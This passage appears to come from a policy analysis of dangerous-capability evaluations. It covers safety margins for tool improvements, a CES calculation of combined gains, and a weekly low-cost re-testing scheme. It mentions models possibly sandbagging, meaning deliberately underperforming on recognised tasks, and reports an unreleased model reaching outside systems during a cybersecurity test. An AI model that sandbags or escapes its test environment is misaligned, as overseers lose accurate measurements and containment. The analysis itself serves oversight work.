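The starting estimate is also uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top of METR's 95% interval was 5.5 times the central estimate, and Cotra points out that METR often has to guess how long people would need for its longest tasks. If a company applied a 6.3-fold margin to the central estimate, measurement error alone could take up most of that margin. Starting from the upper end of the interval would be safer, but with estimates this noisy, it could mean treating many harmless models as dangerous.

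### If the gains do not simply multiply

The formula assumes that a tool multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount. The combined gain is smaller than the formula predicts if models and tools are substitutes, because the tool helps a better model less, and larger if they are strong complements.

The CES function shows by how much. Suppose model progress alone would multiply the horizon by g, and the new tool alone would multiply it by k. Under the CES function, the two together multiply it by

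$$\left(g^{r} + k^{r} - 1\right)^{1/r},$$

whatever the weights on the two inputs. With g at 3.2 and k at 2, the margins are:

| Elasticity σ | Margin needed | The same margin in months of model progress |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 4.2-fold | 7.4 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 8.2 |
| 1 | 6.3-fold | 9.6 |
| 0.8 | 8.2-fold | 11.0 |
| 0.67 | 13.9-fold | 13.7 |

Going from perfect substitutes to an elasticity of 0.67 more than triples the margin, even though each improvement alone has the same effect in every row. The evidence on which models gain more from better tools differs by kind of work, so a company worried about long, open-ended attacks should probably plan for more than 6.3-fold, while one testing short, familiar tasks could plan for less.

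The formula has no solution at an elasticity of 0.5, because each input would then limit the other so tightly that the two separate gains couldn't both be this large. So when the inputs are strong complements, a company that tries one improvement at a time may see little effect and conclude that a small margin is enough.

In the extreme case where models and tools contribute in fixed proportions, model improvements that current tools can't use don't raise scores until the tools catch up. No margin based on recent scores would allow for these improvements, so the company would have to imitate the missing tool in a test.

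### Too many updates to test

The main objection to re-evaluating an AI system whenever its tools change is that nobody could keep up. Some coding harnesses have ten or more releases a week, so if a full evaluation takes a month, at least 40 new versions would come out before it finished. Some evaluations include laboratory studies or expert attacks on the system, which no company can repeat every few days.

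This is a good argument against a full evaluation for every update, but not against checking for a change. OpenAI already runs cheap automated tests on every model the framework covers, and its safety advisers can request "deep dives" if they need more evidence. A company could run the cheap tests on a regular schedule with the latest tools, not only before a deployment.

For example, it could keep a standing set of 100 tasks that resemble the dangerous work and that the current model solves about half the time. Each week it would run every task four times with the newest harness and compare the average score with a baseline from the original harness, also run four times per task. Chance alone would produce a typical difference of at most 3.5 percentage points. Triggering a full evaluation at a rise of 7 points should cause roughly one false alarm a year. A harness that doubles the odds of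 success would raise the score from 50% to 67% and almost certainly trigger one.

The company should compare each week's results with the same fixed baseline, because comparing each version only with the one before would miss a ten-point gain made in one-point steps. 400 runs a week would cost about $770 at the per-task cost of Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench run in Claude Code, a trivial amount for a company that trains such models. Tasks that take an agent days would cost far more, so the standing set would need to use shorter pieces of them.

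A small set like this won't detect a new ability in an area it doesn't cover, and it has to change as models improve, or scores will approach 100% and stop rising. Strong models might also recognise the tasks and deliberately underperform, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and lists as a subject for further research. These are reasons to keep testing each new model fully and to keep testing at a fixed interval as a backstop, perhaps every three or four months given the current pace.

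Early results can quickly lead to a fuller evaluation, as they did with OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reported that after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber abilities. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had reached that level. OpenAI says Astra has this ability "with the right tools and access", so the finding applies to the model and its tooling together.

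The confirmation took about three and a half weeks. A company can avoid most of the danger during such a gap by treating the model as if it has crossed the threshold until the full results are in. OpenAI has done this with some earlier models, and Anthropic's 2025 policy required it whenever the company couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold. A false alarm then wastes the price of a test and may also temporarily cut off customers' access to a harmless system.

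Testing with powerful tools is itself risky. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for stricter safeguards, the early results on Astra and an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. In that incident, according to eWeek, an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI tightened its network controls, paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and estimated that continuous monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. For weekly checks, it makes sense to use simulated tools in a closed environment and save any live access for the full evaluation.
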